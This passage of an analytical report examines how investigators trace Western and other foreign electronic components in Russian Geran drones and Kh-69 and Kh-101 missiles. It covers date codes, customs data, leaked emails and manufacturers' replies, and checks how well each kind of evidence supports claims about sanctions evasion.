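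The manufacturer matched the parts to a single production batch that it had sent to a Hong Kong company in 2017, with an electronics firm in China as the supposed end user. This is stronger evidence than a shared model number, which was weak evidence for the Gumstix module in the Orlan-10. The drones that attacked Saudi Arabia and the one that attacked Ukraine therefore probably contained parts from the same purchase. The Hong Kong company could have split the batch among unrelated customers, but then two of those customers would have had to supply makers of Iranian-designed drones.

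The Hong Kong company is under multilateral sanctions today but was not in 2017, so checking its name against a sanctions list would not have stopped the sale. The trace also makes it hard to generalise about Iranian stocks, because the converter took about three months to get from the factory to the battlefield, while the Japanese part took about six years in the same type of drone.

### Production moves to Alabuga

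In February 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russia planned a factory for Iranian-designed drones. In June the American official John Kirby said the plant, in the Alabuga Special Economic Zone in Tatarstan, could be working by early 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's article *UK Defense Ministry*.

Debris indicates that Russian production began earlier. Ukraine shot down two Shaheds on 27 and 28 July 2023, and CAR concluded from the wreckage that Russia had made them. DefenseMirror's *Russia Localizes Production of Iranian Shahed Kamikaze Drones* reports that their fibreglass airframes lacked an internal structure found in the Iranian ones and that they had a different navigation system. *Russia Is Replicating Iranian Drones and Using Them to Attack Ukraine* (Ismay, 2023) adds that some electronic modules matched those in other Russian-made drones.

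The chips were still foreign. CAR found components from at least 22 companies in at least seven countries, including China, the United States and Switzerland, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has likely started producing its domestic version of Shahed drones*. Army Recognition reported that the British Ministry of Defence judged Russian producers also still needed parts from Iran, which came across the Caspian Sea.

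By October, the wreckage allowed a rough estimate of output. A video taken after a strike showed a stabiliser with the serial number Ы421, and *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia's Shahed-136 Production Rate* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2023) estimated from it that Russia had built at least 400 drones. This assumes that the factory numbered its drones in order from about one, but an arms maker that knows its wreckage will be photographed has some reason to avoid serial numbers that reveal its output.

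Evidence on how Russia obtained the design and what it paid comes from leaked emails and the US Treasury, because debris could not show either. In April 2024 the Treasury sanctioned the Iranian company Sahara Thunder. It described the company as a front for Iran's defence ministry that had helped to finance the sale of thousands of Shaheds to Russia and to set up production at Alabuga.

According to the emails, Sahara Thunder and the Alabuga company signed several agreements for components and metals. Russia paid partly in gold, and payments went through Generation Trading FZE, an intermediary in the United Arab Emirates. CAR and Hayes write that ships then carried advanced components across the Caspian, sometimes with their tracking instruments switched off.

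The emails name a seller, a buyer and a paymaster, which investigators could not have identified from a chip. They also help explain the debris. If Iran supplied finished sub-systems as well as plans, Iran may have bought the Western chips found in early Geran-2s, and there would be no point searching Russian customs records for their importer. Outsiders cannot fully verify the leaked emails. The Treasury's account matches them, but American officials may have read the same leak, so the two sources may not be independent.

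Slides from Alabuga have also leaked. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024), one from late 2022 or early 2023 shows the drone with the 40 to 50 kg warhead of the Iranian original, and other documents show that the plant wanted deadlier warheads. Alabuga was therefore presenting the drone internally at least half a year before CAR identified a Russian-made one.

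The same institute estimated that Alabuga built at least 4,700 drones in the first eight months of 2024. Russian output had reached 3,000 a month by the end of 2025, according to Ukrainian figures in The Kyiv Independent's *Investigation* (2026). The Irish Times' *How Irish electronic components are ending up in Russian attack drones* (2026) gives a Western intelligence estimate of almost 200 a day, about twice that rate. The lower figure fits 2025 better, because that year's 34,000 launches average about 2,800 a month.

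### The February 2026 investigation

Both articles come from an investigation that the Belgian newspaper De Tijd started and ran with OCCRP, the Kyiv Independent and several other European newsrooms. Ukraine's military intelligence agency gave the reporters pictures of hundreds of parts from downed Geran-2s and its analysis of who had made them. The reporters counted 19 apparent manufacturers in eight European countries. Two of them, REMA and Diotec Semiconductor, looked at the pictures and said the parts were not theirs.

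The reporters then searched for the brands in Russian import data from Import Genius, a commercial provider. They found that 178 companies, mostly in China and Hong Kong, had sent 672 shipments of these brands' sanctioned components between January 2024 and March 2025. They found no evidence that any of the European manufacturers had exported directly to Russia or broken sanctions law.

Like the 15,000 shipments that Reuters counted in 2022, these shipments could have gone to any kind of buyer in Russia. A few brands account for much of the total. According to Kyiv Post's *EU-Made Parts Found in Killer Russian Drones Despite Sanctions*, nearly 300 shipments contained parts from the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, and 140 contained restricted parts from TE Connectivity, an Irish-based maker of sensors and connectors.

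Taoglas, an Irish antenna maker, accounts for only five consignments in the Irish Times' analysis, but together they weighed more than 1.3 tonnes. The Irish Times calculates that they could have contained 144,000 antennas, enough for 36,000 Geran-2s. These figures are upper limits, because the newspaper divided the weight by nine grams, the weight of the lightest antennas, and assumed four antennas per drone. The Kometa, the jam-resistant navigation unit that uses them, holds between four and eight. With eight in each, the same cargo would be enough for 18,000 drones, and some of the antennas may have gone into the other Russian weapons that contain Taoglas parts.

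Some of the traders seem unusual. The Yusha Group, a fabric company in Hubei, sent 490 kg of Taoglas antennas to Quasar in St Petersburg in January 2024. The United States had sanctioned Quasar a year earlier, and the EU sanctioned Yusha a year after the delivery. In April 2024 the battery maker Rigel, already under EU sanctions, imported 450 kg of TE connectors of a type that the Geran-2 uses.

### Parts that arrive inside other parts

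One of the drones, which failed to explode in 2025, came from the Kupol plant in Izhevsk, Russia's other Geran-2 producer. Ukrainian intelligence took it apart and found a rotary encoder from the Austrian company ams-OSRAM in its servo drives, the small motors with built-in control that move parts of the drone. An encoder measures how far a shaft has turned.

The analysts dated the encoder to 2024. ams-OSRAM told reporters that it had delivered the part to a company in Hong Kong in July 2024, and that the part had then gone to a company in China, which ams-OSRAM regarded as the end user. The contract forbade military use.

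The Chinese company could have resold the encoder to Russia or built it into a larger product and sold that. Leaked Russian customs records list no deliveries of ams-OSRAM products after early 2024, so The Kyiv Independent considers it more likely that the encoder arrived inside a Chinese-made device such as the servo drive. Leaked records can have gaps, but the place where the analysts found the encoder also supports this explanation.

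A customs declaration for a servo drive has the customs code for that kind of motor and may give the Chinese manufacturer's brand, but it doesn't list the chips inside. A search for "ams-OSRAM" would therefore miss the encoders even if thousands of them crossed the border.

A Bosch spark plug in the same drone took a similar route. Bosch said that its factories in China had made the plug in the summer of 2024 and sold it there. Ukrainian intelligence found it in a Chinese-made MD550 engine that had entered Russia fully assembled. Although the plug has a German brand, it was never in the EU, so European customs officers could not have stopped it.

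OCCRP's trade data contain no shipments of sanctioned parts from five of the 19 manufacturers: ams-OSRAM, Bosch, REMA, Complex Automotive Bearings and the fuel-pump maker Pierburg. Bearings, pumps and spark plugs could plausibly arrive inside finished engines. But the reporters searched only for sanctioned components, so an unrestricted part could have been imported under its own name without appearing in the results.

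An investigator who suspects this route has to search for the assembly instead, and needs to know who made it and how the importer described it. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found shipments of engines, pistons and carbon-fibre sheets from China for the Shahed family. Some of the goods had entered Russia as snowmobile components, and college students were the registered owners of at least one supplier.

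### Why the component counts differ

Ukrainian intelligence counted 294 foreign parts in a Geran-2 from Alabuga and 112 in one from Kupol. Its report describes Alabuga as having "the maximum integration into global supply chains". But the Alabuga drone also contains more Russian-made parts, while the Kupol drone relies more on Chinese ones.

Alabuga can use more Russian-made units and still have a higher count of foreign parts, because those units contain many imported chips. Its power distribution unit alone contains American, European, Japanese and Taiwanese processors, converters, transistors and connectors. If Kupol buys a finished Chinese unit, the analysts may count it as one foreign part or open it and count every chip. They opened at least the servo drives, but the published accounts don't give a general rule. The gap between 294 and 112 is therefore poor evidence that Alabuga depends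 more on foreign suppliers.

Reports of the investigation by its partners and other outlets give other figures. The Irish Times' *Russia imports huge quantities of Irish components for use in suicide drones* (2026) came out on the same day as the newspaper's longer story but gives a different total. The Brussels Times' *Belgian and European tech uncovered in Russian drones* (2026) repeats De Tijd's figures, while Brussels Signal's *Russian drones packed with European tech* (2026) and Odessa Journal's *EU technology powers Russian drone strikes on Ukraine* each give another set.

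| Outlet | Figure | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The Kyiv Independent | 294 | Foreign parts in an Alabuga drone |
| The Kyiv Independent | 112 | Foreign parts in a Kupol drone |
| The Irish Times, long story | About 300 | Foreign parts in the Geran-2 |
| The Irish Times, news story | Almost 500 | Foreign parts in the Geran-2 |
| The Brussels Times | 112 of 687 | Parts from 19 European companies |
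| Brussels Signal | Close to half | Share of parts with foreign products |
| Odessa Journal | 112 on average | Western-made parts per drone |

"About 300" is almost certainly 294 rounded up. The number 112 refers in some places to all the foreign parts in one drone and in others to European parts alone. Both counts may be right, since OCCRP also counts over a hundred European parts. But a drone with 112 foreign parts, many of them Chinese, can't contain 112 European ones, so the European parts must come from the Alabuga drone or from several drones together. The Odessa Journal's average seems to combine the two counts.

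If 687 is the total for the Alabuga drone, 294 foreign parts would be 43% of it, which might explain "close to half". But the remaining parts, almost 400, would then have to be Russian or unidentified, and OCCRP writes that only a few dozen are Russian. "Almost 500" doesn't match any of the other figures and may be a total for several drones. The best numbers to quote are 294 and 112, because each refers to one drone from a known factory.

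Comparisons with older counts are also unreliable, and they do not show that Russia uses six times as many foreign parts as Iran did. *Revealed* (Boffey, 2023), published in the Guardian, described a Ukrainian document that listed more than 50 Western electrical components. CAR's sample works out at about 100 documented components per drone, but some of these drones came down intact, whereas CAR's teams mostly see wrecks.

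### The manufacturers' replies

Most of the companies replied that they had stopped selling to Russia and couldn't track their parts after the first sale. The Swiss company u-blox, which makes the drone's satellite receivers, suggested that intermediaries had resold or smuggled them, or that someone had removed them from other products. Nexperia said that it did not sell to Russia even through distributors and could not tell how the parts had got there.

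Infineon, a German chipmaker, had too little information to confirm the dates of two transistors that Ukrainian analysts had dated to 2023 and 2024. Its distribution contracts ban resale to Russia, and it prints the ban on every delivery note. According to customs data, more than 20 Russian trading companies still imported Infineon products in 2024. They bought them from wholesalers in China, Hong Kong and Turkey that have no contract with Infineon and so are not bound by its contractual ban.

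Taoglas said that neither it nor its distributors had ever sold to the companies in the trade data, and that its systems had blocked the sanctioned ones as soon as they were listed. Both statements can be true, because the data show the last seller before the Russian border, who may be several sales away from a Taoglas distributor. The Yusha Group was also not under EU sanctions when it sent its antennas. When Taoglas parts turned up in Russian glide bombs, the company traced them to a shipment of thousands it had sold to a Chinese customer in 2017.

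Two German companies gave explanations that are harder to test. Würth Elektronik could not rule out that Russia was using stock delivered before the sanctions, and TDK Electronics said it could not fully trace small orders, according to DroneXL's *German parts inside Russian Geran drones* (2026). Stock delivered before the sanctions can't account for the many parts with date codes from 2023 onwards.

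DroneXL also suggests that Russia may import washing machines and refrigerators and strip them for chips. US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo made a similar claim about dishwashers and refrigerators in May 2022, and politicians and newspapers repeated it for years. CAR and Hayes write that no evidence directly supports the claim. It would also be a strange way to supply a factory that builds thousands of drones a month, since wholesalers in Hong Kong sell new chips by the reel.

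Bosch took "appropriate measures" after learning in 2025 of a spark plug in a drone, but has not published what they were. It told Euronews, for *German made components found in Russian drones despite EU sanctions* (2026), that it supplies nothing to Russia and has instructed its staff worldwide not to do business there. That instruction would not cover a spark plug sold to an engine maker in China.

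Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, finds such answers inadequate after four years of war. He wants manufacturers and their large distributors to do more, and has invited the manufacturers to send people to Kyiv to read the markings and identify the mid-level distributors where the routes to Russia begin. The ams-OSRAM reply suggests that this could work, at least for the first few sales, because the company was able to name a month, a place and a supposed end user even for a very inexpensive part.

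### A partial move to Chinese parts

In 2023, American companies made as much as 80% of the components in some versions of the Shahed. Their share has since fallen and the Chinese share has risen, according to the Ukrainian intelligence assessments that DroneXL reports. Vlasiuk says that Chinese manufacturers now make most of the imported parts. But the intelligence report on the Alabuga drone still gives American companies the largest share. The two statements may cover different parts, since a count of electronics leaves out the engines, pistons and airframe materials that come from China.

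A more direct comparison comes from Daly (2026), in *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones*, published by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. She compares an Alabuga drone that struck the Kyiv region in February 2025 with one that struck Ivano-Frankivsk on 24 March 2026, using Ukrainian forensic documents. Chinese products had replaced some of the simpler parts. The more demanding ones were still Western and had newer date codes:

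| Manufacturer | Part in the 2026 drone | Made |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon, Germany | Communication chip | May 2025 |
| STMicroelectronics, Switzerland | Microcontroller | July 2025 |
| Analog Devices, United States | Chip of unstated type | November 2025 |
| FTDI, United Kingdom | USB interface converter | 2025 |

The FTDI converter in the older drone dated from 2023, so the factory had evidently bought the same model again. The Analog Devices chip was between 114 and 143 days old when the drone struck, only slightly older than the voltage converter had been in the Iranian Shahed of 2023. Three years of additional sanctions had not obviously delayed the parts that went from manufacture to use most quickly.

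Two drones are a small sample, and both came from the same plant. Daly's claim that these components are not readily available on the open market is also doubtful, because the Kyiv Independent asked Russian traders for American and European chips in the name of an arms manufacturer and received numerous offers.

Someone had deliberately damaged many of the markings on parts in these drones, and the Ukrainian analysts had to reconstruct some of them. If this becomes common, it will hinder tracing more than any change of supplier, because the manufacturer can't look up the sale of a chip that has lost its lot code, even if it is still recognisable as an Analog Devices part.

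Vlasiuk has reported that Swiss STMicroelectronics parts keep appearing but Dutch parts no longer do, according to Euromaidan Press' *German, Japanese, Swiss, American, Taiwanese, British — all 2025-made parts found*. Among brands with published figures in the 2024–2025 customs data, the Dutch company Nexperia had by far the most shipments. Its parts may have become harder to buy, or Russian designers may have replaced them with Chinese equivalents, which is easy to do for simple transistors and diodes.

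Newer models don't show a steady move away from American chips either. American companies made more than three-quarters of the components in the on-board computer of the jet-powered Geran-4, according to Militarnyi's *Geran-4’s On-Board Computer* (2026). The American share of the whole drone is probably lower, because the computer contains the parts that are hardest to replace. The Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone* reports that American companies also made most of the Western parts in a Geran-5 that Ukraine downed in the first days of 2026.

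The date stamps on finished drones suggest that Russia keeps few in reserve. A Shahed-type drone that hit Kharkiv on 4 June 2026 was only days old, according to Kohanets in *Days old Shahed drone strike on Kharkiv signals Russia is running*. If so, a shortage of an essential part would soon leave Russia with fewer drones to launch, unless the factory had stockpiled that part.

### Drones recovered in the 2026 Iran war

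The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with drones and missiles against countries across the region. According to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, the United Arab Emirates displayed wreckage on 3 March that it identified as Shahed-136, Shahed-107 and Shahed-238 drones. The display established which models Iran was using but did not identify their suppliers.

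Much of the reporting on the drones' electronics relied on older evidence. NAKO's *Western Technology Found in Iran’s ‘Shahed’ Drones* appeared during the war but describes the group's findings from 2022. UNITED24 Media's *Western components helped Iranian Shahed drones reach Cyprus, Dubai and beyond* takes its count of 31 foreign electronic components in the Shahed-107 from the Ukrainian database. These are reasonable guides to what Iran was buying a few years ago, but they can't show whether it was still getting new Western chips in 2026. That would require someone to publish date codes from the new wreckage. None of this reporting comes close to the American investigation of the Shahed that struck the Tower 22 base in Jordan in 2024.

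A drone that hit the British air base at Akrotiri in Cyprus in early March contained a Russian Kometa-B navigation unit, according to a Times report summarised in Cyprus Mail's *Drone which hit Cyprus contained Russian technology* (2026). Ukrainians had first seen this version of the unit in Russian drones the previous December. Hezbollah launched the drone from Lebanon, according to Euromaidan Press, and Britain sent the recovered parts to a laboratory.

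Daly reports that a complete Geran-2 from the Kupol plant also turned up in the United Arab Emirates in early March. If so, drones and parts were by then moving from Russia to Iran, the opposite direction from 2022. Investigators who find a German or American chip in a Shahed in the Gulf now have to work out whether Russia or Iran built the drone before they decide which country's importers to look for.

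## Kh-69 and Kh-101 cruise missiles: what manufacturing dates say about sanctions

A production code on the wreck of a Russian cruise missile can show roughly when the missile was built, and date codes show when many of its chips were made. Investigators have published both kinds of date for the Kh-101, a long-range missile that Russian bombers carry, and the Kh-69, a smaller air-launched missile with a range of at least 300 kilometres.

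The dates when a chip and a missile were made limit when the chip can have reached the factory. If a missile built in May 2024 contains a foreign chip made in November 2023, the chip must have travelled to Russia within about six months, so a supply line was open during that time. A chip made in 2019 and found in the same missile could have arrived at any time in the previous five years or so, which makes it weak evidence about sanctions.

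### Missiles fired within weeks of production

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) infers the quarter in which a Kh-101 was built from the missile's 13-digit production code. CAR's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022) describes four missiles that a team examined on 25 November 2022, two days after a large attack on Kyiv. The last row of the table comes from Vlasiuk, who dated the Kh-101s that hit Kyiv in May 2026 for the Financial Times, as Tunik-Fryz reports in *Russian missiles used in Kyiv attack contained over 100 Western components* (2026).

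| Built | Used | Greatest possible age |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2018 | June 2022 | Just over 4 years |
| October–December 2019 | 10 October 2022 | 3 years |
| July–September 2022 | 23 November 2022 | Under 5 months |
| October–November 2022 | 23 November 2022 | Under 8 weeks |
| April–June 2026 | 14 May 2026 | Just over 6 weeks |

In December 2023 CAR added seven more Kh-101s from attacks between November 2022 and September 2023. Russia used three of them within two months of production and another three within three months. CAR counted from the earliest date each code allowed, so the missiles may have been newer.

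CAR thought this speed was probably a sign of strain. Damien Spleeters, its deputy director of operations, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the pressure on production "might not be indefinitely sustainable". But Russia built 420 Kh-101s in 2023, up from 56 in 2021, according to RUSI figures in Swissinfo's *Type of Russian missile that struck Kyiv children’s hospital includes Swiss components* (2024), a reprint of a Financial Times article. The short interval between production and use suggests that Russia had few older Kh-101s left, but it is a poor guide to how many new ones the factory could build. Sanctions may still have made production harder. The private intelligence firm Dallas found shortages of key components even as output rose, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Increases Kh-101 Missile Production Despite Component Shortages*.

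A new missile can contain old chips. In an article that Mamul.am reposted in 2022, a researcher at Conflict Armament Research (CAR) gave two possible explanations for the new Kh-101s: Russia had found ways around the sanctions, or it had large stocks of components from before the war. Manufacturing dates could not show which was right at the time, because most of the components that CAR could date in Russian weapons were made between 2014 and 2021. In March 2023, CAR first saw parts made after the invasion, which meant that pre-war stocks could not be the whole explanation.

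### The dated parts of one Kh-69

The most detailed published set of dates comes from a Kh-69 that Ukrainian forces recovered near Kyiv on 28 August 2024. Marks on the missile dated its manufacture to between April and June 2024. CAR's investigators documented almost 800 intact components, and CAR and Hayes give the year and origin of 466 of them. Nearly half were Russian. The Russian share was 29% among parts made in 2021, 90% among those made in 2023 and 94% among those made in 2024.

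These percentages rest on very different numbers of parts. Russian parts from 2023 alone make up 45% of the sample, which is about 210 parts. Since fewer than half of the 466 were Russian, at most 24 Russian parts remain for all the other years together. Allowing for rounding, the counts must fall within these ranges:

| Year of manufacture | Russian share | Russian parts | Foreign parts |
|---|---|---|---|
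| 2021 | 29% | 2–9 | 5–22 |
| 2023 | 90% | 208–212 | 22–24 |
| 2024 | 94% | 15–17 | 1 |

The figure for 2021 is therefore based on at most 31 parts, and a few more parts of either origin could change it a lot. The figure for 2023 is much more reliable. CAR and Hayes mention Belarusian parts from 2024, so the single foreign part from that year was probably Belarusian. If so, the dated sample contains no Western part made in 2024.

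The 22 to 24 foreign parts from 2023 are the best evidence of an open supply line, because they must have reached Russia between January 2023 and June 2024. But "foreign" includes Chinese and Belarusian parts, and CAR and Hayes do not say how many of these parts had Western brands. The remaining foreign parts, at least 187, date from 2022 or from between 2009 and 2020.

### Substitution, old stock or missing dates

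The high Russian share among newer parts could mean that Russian industry had replaced imports it could no longer get. The types of part fit this explanation quite well, since substitution would probably go faster with single transistors than with more complex circuits. Of 39 MOSFETs (transistors that switch or control current) from the on-board computer and thermal camera, 30 were Russian. Of 71 voltage converters, only 20 were Russian, while 37 came from American companies.

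But the same pattern could appear even if Russia had replaced no foreign parts. Russian suppliers that make parts to order can deliver within months, while foreign parts bought in bulk may sit in storage for years. The newest parts in a missile would then be mostly Russian in any year, with or without sanctions. So the rise from 29% to 90% doesn't measure how much Russia replaced foreign parts with its own.

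Pre-war stock could account for most of the foreign parts, since so many of them are old, but not for those made in 2023. Russia could also be drawing on old stock and substituting its own parts at the same time, because a factory might use up its old American converters while it switches to Russian transistors.

The sample may also be unrepresentative, because it leaves out more than 300 of the intact parts and everything the impact destroyed. If Russian parts usually have plain dates and many Western ones have private codes, the sample overstates the Russian share. Deliberate erasure would have the same effect if it mainly affected newly smuggled chips. According to Newsweek's *Russia Caught Trying to Conceal Key Detail About Its Cruise Missiles*, Gary Somerville of RUSI said that someone had removed, or tried to remove, serial numbers or branding from components in some Russian weapons,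 though not consistently.

The possible effect of this bias has a limit. If all the missing intact parts were foreign and made in 2023, which is very unlikely, the Russian share for that year would fall from 90% to about 37%, but the number of Russian parts made that year would still be about 210.

More wrecks could separate these explanations if investigators compared the same positions on the same circuit boards:

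| Explanation | Same model, built before the invasion | Same model, built in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian parts replaced foreign ones | Foreign parts where the 2024 missile has Russian ones | Russian parts in those positions, and perhaps in more |
| Foreign parts come from pre-war stock | The same foreign parts | Foreign parts still dated 2021 or earlier |
| Russian suppliers deliver sooner | Mostly Russian parts among the newest | Mostly Russian parts among the newest |

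To check for bias, a laboratory would have to recover the dates on a sample of the unreadable parts and see whether the shares changed.

A Kh-69 built before the invasion may be impossible to find, because the missile entered service only in 2023 or 2024, although Russia was testing the design by 2018. The Kh-69 may also be unusual in how it was made. In UNN's *The Kyiv Scientific Research Institute of Forensic Expertise told about the equipment*, the Kyiv forensic expert Andriy Kulchytskyi says the Russians assembled it from elements of the Iskander, Kalibr and Kh-101 missiles. The Kh-101 is better suited to the comparison, since CAR has already examined examples built in 2018, 2019 and 2022.

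Hubina (2025) reports in *Over 100 foreign components identified in Russian drones and missiles* that Ukrainian military intelligence published a list of foreign parts from another Kh-69 in September 2025. That list is not enough on its own for this test, because without the Russian parts it cannot show which parts replaced which.

### Evidence from 2026

Newer wrecks suggest that substitution has not been steady. The Kinzhal is an air-launched ballistic missile whose on-board computer used Texas Instruments processors. Russian developers tried to replace them with domestic chips in 2023, but the computer from a Kinzhal shot down in May 2026 had American processors again, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Failed to Achieve Import Substitution for Kinzhal Missiles* (2026). Vlasiuk, who supplied this information, concludes that the Russian chips did not perform well enough. *РФ масово використовує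 американські чипи у ракетах* (Костенко, 2026) reports that in October he dated the failed attempt to 2025, though he may have meant a wider effort than the one on the Kinzhal's computer.

The return of American processors to the Kinzhal is good evidence that the replacements were unsatisfactory. It is weaker evidence of new imports, because Militarnyi gives no manufacturing dates for the processors. The same article describes a circuit board from an Iskander missile with AMD chips from 1996 and a Texas Instruments processor marked 1986. If the Russian arms industry still has processors that old, the ones in the Kinzhal could also have come from old stock.

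The Kh-101 provides clearer evidence of recent supply. A Kh-101 used in the attack of 20 January 2026 contained parts made in 2024 and 2025, Tunik-Fryz reports. Its electronics included parts from Texas Instruments, AMD, Kyocera AVX, the German company Harting and the Dutch company Nexperia, and several Chinese and Taiwanese parts. The report does not match the new dates to brands, so some of the newest parts may have been Chinese. Still, Russia could not have stockpiled parts made in 2024 before the invasion. The Kh-69 therefore seems a poor basis for saying that Russia's missile makers have largely stopped using foreign electronics.

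### The missile type that struck Okhmatdyt

On 8 July 2024 a missile hit the Okhmatdyt children's hospital in Kyiv, killing two people and injuring more than 50. Open-source evidence and missile experts pointed to a Russian Kh-101, according to Bellingcat's *Russian Missile Identified in Kyiv Children’s Hospital Attack* (2024). Specialists at the Kyiv forensic institute identified the type from more than 30 fragments. Russia denied targeting the hospital and, without offering evidence, blamed a Ukrainian air-defence missile.

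The Western parts that many reports then attributed to the missile came from a different Kh-101, which Russia had fired that January. Ukrainian analysts had found 16 Western-made electronic components in it, two from STMicroelectronics and the rest from American companies including Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and Intel. Spravdi's *The Russian Kh-101 missile that destroyed the Okhmatdyt hospital* cites this analysis under a headline that says the hospital missile itself "was made using Western components". That is very likely, since both missiles were the same type, but it is an inference from the January wreckage.

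The Financial Times also found Russian filings showing that companies had imported identical parts through China in 2023. As with the Gumstix modules in the Orlan-10, the parts were the same models, but this does not tie any delivery to a missile. The filings named Western brands but listed the parts as made in China, Malaysia, the Philippines, Taiwan or Thailand, so a search for goods made in the United States would have found none of these chips.

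Sixteen is also a low count, because much of a missile does not survive. According to an analysis by the Ukrainian president's office, a complete Kh-101 can contain more than 50 different foreign parts, and the Financial Times reported that the missile used in May 2026 had more than 100 Western components. The first figure seems to be for types of part, while the second may include every piece. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Kh-101 Missile* lists 138 components, but a few of the manufacturers are Russian.

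Those who think the sanctions have worked point to the quality of the missiles. Oleksandr Lytvynenko, then secretary of Ukraine's security council, said Russia could produce large numbers of missiles but that many were very poor. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann estimated that as many as 20% of Russian cruise missiles might fail, partly because civilian chips perform poorly in flight conditions. Without a pre-invasion failure rate, it is hard to know how much of this is due to sanctions. Hoffmann saw no sign that the missile that hit the hospital had malfunctioned.

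### Missiles compared with drones

CAR and Hayes also compared the origins of 3,211 components from Russian missiles and drones documented between February 2022 and April 2025:

| Weapon | Foreign | Russian | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic and cruise missiles | 52.5% | 36.2% | 11.2% |
| Drones | 67.7% | 7.4% | 24.9% |

Missiles would still have a larger share of Russian parts than drones, 36.2% against 32.3%, even if every unidentified drone part were Russian and every unidentified missile part were foreign. The sample of wrecks is a bigger concern because a single Kh-69 can yield hundreds of components, so one well-preserved missile could greatly affect the average.

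Russian missiles probably contain more domestic parts than the Geran-2 drone because an established arms industry designed them under rules that favour Russian components. The Geran-2 began as an Iranian drone built around commercial electronics, and Russia needs tens of thousands of them a year. This difference is not evidence that missile makers responded to sanctions more successfully than drone makers, because it doesn't measure how either weapon changed over time.

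Even in the sample's missiles, more than half the components were foreign, and that has not changed much in newer models. *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026) reports dozens of American and European components in ballistic missiles. *Russia’s new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology* (Mukhina, 2026) gives a Ukrainian count of 93 foreign parts, 52 of them American, in a new small cruise missile.

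### KB Navis and Morion

Investigators can learn more about supply from the Russian companies that make a missile's sub-systems than from the missile factory. KB Navis, which CAR identified from its SN-99 satellite-navigation unit, is a good example because Russia uses the unit widely.

In July 2022 Conflict Armament Research (CAR) found identical boards in the satellite receivers of the Kalibr, Kh-59 and Kh-101 cruise missiles and the 9M544 guided rocket, according to Militarnyi's *Russia assembles weapons from foreign components of several manufacturers*. CAR's *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022) adds that the Kh-101 shares parts of its on-board computer with the Ka-52 attack helicopter. A shortage of parts for one of these shared units could therefore affect several weapons.

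Before the invasion, KB Navis bought navigation equipment from a European subsidiary. After its European purchases stopped in early 2022, it bought more from China, though China and Hong Kong had already supplied a significant part of its imports. Their share rose further in 2023 and 2024.

Ukraine sanctioned KB Navis in April 2023, the United States in February 2024, and the EU and the United Kingdom in November 2024. The European sales ended at least a year before the first of these sanctions, so the general export controls or the seller's own caution must have stopped them.

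KB Navis kept producing SN-99 units for at least a year after the European purchases stopped. Russia used units made in March 2023 in strikes on Ukraine, according to the research group Frontelligence Insight, whose findings 112.ua summarises. The manufacturing date does not show how old the chips inside were, and KB Navis may have had some of them in stock.

The second company, JSC Morion, makes oscillators, which produce the steady signal that electronics use to keep time. CAR found Morion-branded parts in Iskander-M, Kinzhal and Kh-101 missiles, among other weapons. Before 2022 Morion had received 395 contracts to supply Russia's missile, rocket and aerospace industry, so its parts are unlikely to have ended up in missiles by accident. The United States sanctioned Morion in October 2024 and the EU did so in February 2025.

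Morion was still importing components in September 2025, when CAR and Hayes published their findings. Companies in Europe, North America and Asia sent the goods to a company in China, which shipped them on to Russia. The United States had sanctioned that Chinese company but the EU had not, so a European exporter that checked its customer only against the EU's list would not have found it there.

The Morion case also matters for interpreting the Kh-69's Russian parts, because CAR's method counts a Morion oscillator as Russian even if Morion needs imported components or equipment to make it. The trade records do not show what Morion did with each delivery, but the problem extends beyond Morion. RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* describes critical dependencies on foreign technologies and materials in Russia's air-defence industry and recommends disrupting the supply of materials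 for its microelectronics. If missile makers replace an American transistor with a Russian one, they may still depend on imports indirectly, through the transistor's manufacturer.

In July 2025, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine named more than 70 companies involved in developing and producing the Kh-101, dozens of which were not under Western sanctions (*Dozens of X-101 missile manufacturers remain unsanctioned*, 2025). Western governments could still act against such companies.

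### Chips from dishwashers and refrigerators

American officials were optimistic about the controls in spring 2022. The Republic of Agora (2023) quotes Raimondo as saying in April that sanctions had blocked Russian access to "almost all semiconductors, night-vision goggles, avionics". In May, she told the US Senate that Russia was taking parts from household appliances for military use. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the appliance claim in a speech that September.

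Russia may have been short of chips that spring. *Russian import of critical components* (Bilousova, Gribanovskiy and colleagues, 2023) describes a "full recovery" of these imports by the end of 2022, which implies that they had fallen. But a temporary shortage does not show that anyone was dismantling refrigerators for their chips, and there was little reason to do so after imports recovered.

Date codes can't be used to test the claim that Russia takes chips from household appliances, since a chip made in 2017 could have come from a used dishwasher or a reel of unused parts. The type and condition of the part are more useful. CAR has found inertial measurement units, satellite-navigation modules and reprogrammable chips in Russian weapons, and a refrigerator is an unlikely source for any of them. Removing a chip from an old circuit board would also probably leave traces of solder or heat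 damage, but CAR and Hayes report no direct evidence for the claim.

The story may have started because appliance makers and missile makers buy some of the same commercial chips. An investigator who looked up a part from a wreck might well find it listed in a catalogue as suitable for washing machines.

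## A North Korean missile fired by Russia: what manufacturers' sales records revealed

A foreign chip in a Russian missile may have arrived legally before 2022, so investigators need to know when it was made. The date matters much less in a North Korean missile. The UN Security Council has banned the country's ballistic missile programme since 2006, so nearly every modern foreign chip in such a missile got there in breach of sanctions, and investigators mainly want to know who sold it.

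On 2 January 2024 a ballistic missile hit Kharkiv, Ukraine. A Conflict Armament Research team examined its rocket motor and tail section on 10 and 11 January (*Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine*, 2024). The missile resembled the Russian Iskander, but its tail was about 110 cm across rather than 95 cm, and it had different actuators, which steer the missile by moving vanes in its exhaust. The bolts around the igniter matched those in official photographs from a North Korean factory. A barometer had a handwritten Korean character on it, and several parts carried the number 112.

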